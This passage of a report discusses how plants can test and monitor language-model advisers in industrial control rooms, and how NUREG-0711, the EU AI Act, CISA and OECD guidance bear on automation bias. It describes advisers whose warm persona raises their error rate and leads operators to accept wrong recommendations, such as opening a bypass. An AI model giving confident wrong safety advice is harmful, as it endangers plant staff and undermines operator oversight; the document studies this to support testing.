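They can first test both systems without operators, using the same recorded upsets with known causes. Suppose the neutral system is wrong 5% of the time and the persona raises this to 8%, a 60% increase, which was the average in the experiments with retrained models. Detecting that difference would take about 1,060 upsets per system if the two sets were independent, but using the same upsets for both should reduce the number. The set needs to include many rare faults and failed sensors, as well as versions in which an operator suggests the wrong cause.

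Operators would then use each complete system in the simulator. The main measure would be unsafe actions per upset rather than the unsafe acceptance rate, because the systems will differ in the number and kind of mistakes they make. A warm system could have the lower unsafe acceptance rate only because its mistakes were more obvious.

This comparison shows a buyer which system is safer, but not why. It is also expensive, because detecting even the rise in unsafe actions from the earlier example, from 1.5% of recommendations to 3.84%, would take about 740 independent recommendations per system. The test without operators is much cheaper, so a system that fails it should not go on to the simulator.

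### After installation

Testing has to continue once the adviser is in use, because the plant, the model and the operators all change. CISA recommends logging the system's inputs and outputs and setting thresholds below which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. It also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. A supplier's update can change a model's tone and accuracy at the same time, so the plant should repeat the test on recorded upsets before accepting the update.

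In live operation, nobody knows immediately which advice was wrong. Maintenance staff may find out days later, when they open a valve. Engineers should review a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as those that ended badly, because reviewing only the bad outcomes would miss wrong advice that happened to do no harm.

Engineers would need to verify about 480 diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the adviser's error rate from 5% to 8%. At ten diagnoses a day, this would take about seven weeks if they verified every one and about eight months if they verified one in five. A threshold for switching the adviser off is therefore of limited use against a gradual decline in accuracy.

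Changes in checking should show up sooner, because the control system can record each time an operator opens a trend before acting. Managers should not use these records to discipline individuals, since operators would learn to open the trend without reading it. Plants should insert wrong recommendations only in refresher training, never in live operation, so that they can measure the unsafe acceptance rate without endangering anyone.

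### Requirements and official guidance

The most direct precedent for such a trial is NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use to review how a company designs and tests a control room. Under its third revision, from 2012, the company should set acceptance criteria and then run a final validation in which representative operators use the complete design in a realistic simulator. The scenarios should include instrument and display failures, and the company should continue to monitor human performance after installation.

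NUREG-0711 is guidance for reviewers, not a regulation. It covers only nuclear plants and predates advisers based on language models. Still, an adviser that names the wrong fault is similar enough to a failed display that a validation that didn't test wrong advice would be hard to defend.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

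These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

Many control-room advisers may fall outside Article 14. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, its user is an officially designated critical entity, and it serves digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An adviser in a power station might qualify, but chemical plants and oil refineries are not on the list. Their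 advisers could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

The meaning of "safety component" is harder to settle. The draft excludes systems that are merely supportive or informational, but it counts as high-risk a system that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability or shutdown procedures. Under the 2026 regulation, a system intended solely for user assistance has no safety function, but the definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. A supplier could call its adviser "user assistance", and a regulator could argue that a wrong recommendation to open a bypass is such a failure.

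If a system is on the high-risk list, its supplier cannot easily get it exempted by describing its advice as preparation for a human decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat general background information as preparatory and a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role. Under that reading, an assistant that finds the cooling-system manual could be exempt, but one that recommends opening the bypass could not.

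Making operators aware of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since a warning alone does not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider might satisfy the requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual, without changing a design that encourages overreliance.

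Nuclear regulators have begun to discuss what they should ask of AI in nuclear plants. *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators* (Kraev, 2024) reports that the British, American and Canadian regulators said in 2024 that AI would need the right balance of trust between operators and the system. The consultancy Adelard has since studied trust, overreliance and the loss of skills for the British regulator.

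The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, ran an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and developers worked through a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. The main conclusion, according to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, was that an explainable AI system is not enough where safety is at stake, and plants still need several independent layers of protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physical models. This supports having ordinary software select the readings in an adviser's message. The exercise produced recommendations for future standards, including on uncertainty and validation, but no binding rules.

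CISA's guidance is also voluntary, but it applies to industrial control systems in general. CISA warns that overreliance can lead operators to miss safety information and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". An adviser leaves the decision to the operator, so the guidance does not rule one out. But if operators accept 97% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, the model's advice determines many of their decisions in practice.

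None of these texts addresses an adviser's warmth, and neither published account of the nuclear exercise mentions it, but the texts' general provisions could still cover it. A reviewer using NUREG-0711 could ask for validation with the exact wording operators will see. Article 14 requires an interface that allows effective oversight, and a supplier would struggle to argue that its interface did so if a trial showed that a cheerful tone raised unsafe acceptance by 15 points.
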